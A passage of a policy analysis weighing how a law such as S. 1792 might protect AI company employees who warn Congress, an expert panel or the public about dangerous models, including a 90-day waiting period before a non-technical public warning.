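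Under S. 1792, the employee in version B could also give a member of Congress a confidential warning and stay protected from retaliation. The member could then question the company at a hearing or use constitutional immunity to describe the danger publicly. This puts a second person between the employee and the public, but that person may not understand biology. Members also have political reasons to publicise some warnings and ignore others, so they would do better to consult the expert panel before speaking.

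A law could also protect a public warning that leaves out the technical details. It might let an employee name the company and the model, state the kind of danger or the broken promise, and say that an authority has the evidence.

Such a warning would be less persuasive than the documents, but it would let journalists and legislators ask the company and the authority specific questions. The law could require the authority to publish a short answer within a fixed time, stating whether it had reviewed the evidence and whether it had the power to act. If it said it lacked the power, legislators would know what to change in the law.

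On balance, Congress should protect public disclosure, but in a narrower form than AIWI and CARMA propose. An insider would normally report to an authority or the expert panel first, and could publish a warning without technical details if there was no adequate response within, for example, 90 days. In an emergency, the insider could publish sooner but would have to alert the authority at the same time. The law would need to protect insiders from trade-secret and contract claims as well as dismissal, because a lawsuit could ruin an employee even if they kept their job.

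Ninety days could be too long when millions of people are already using a model, but officials might need more time to repeat a difficult biological test. The panel could shorten the period when the evidence looked serious, or extend it once if the company agreed to restrict the model in the meantime.
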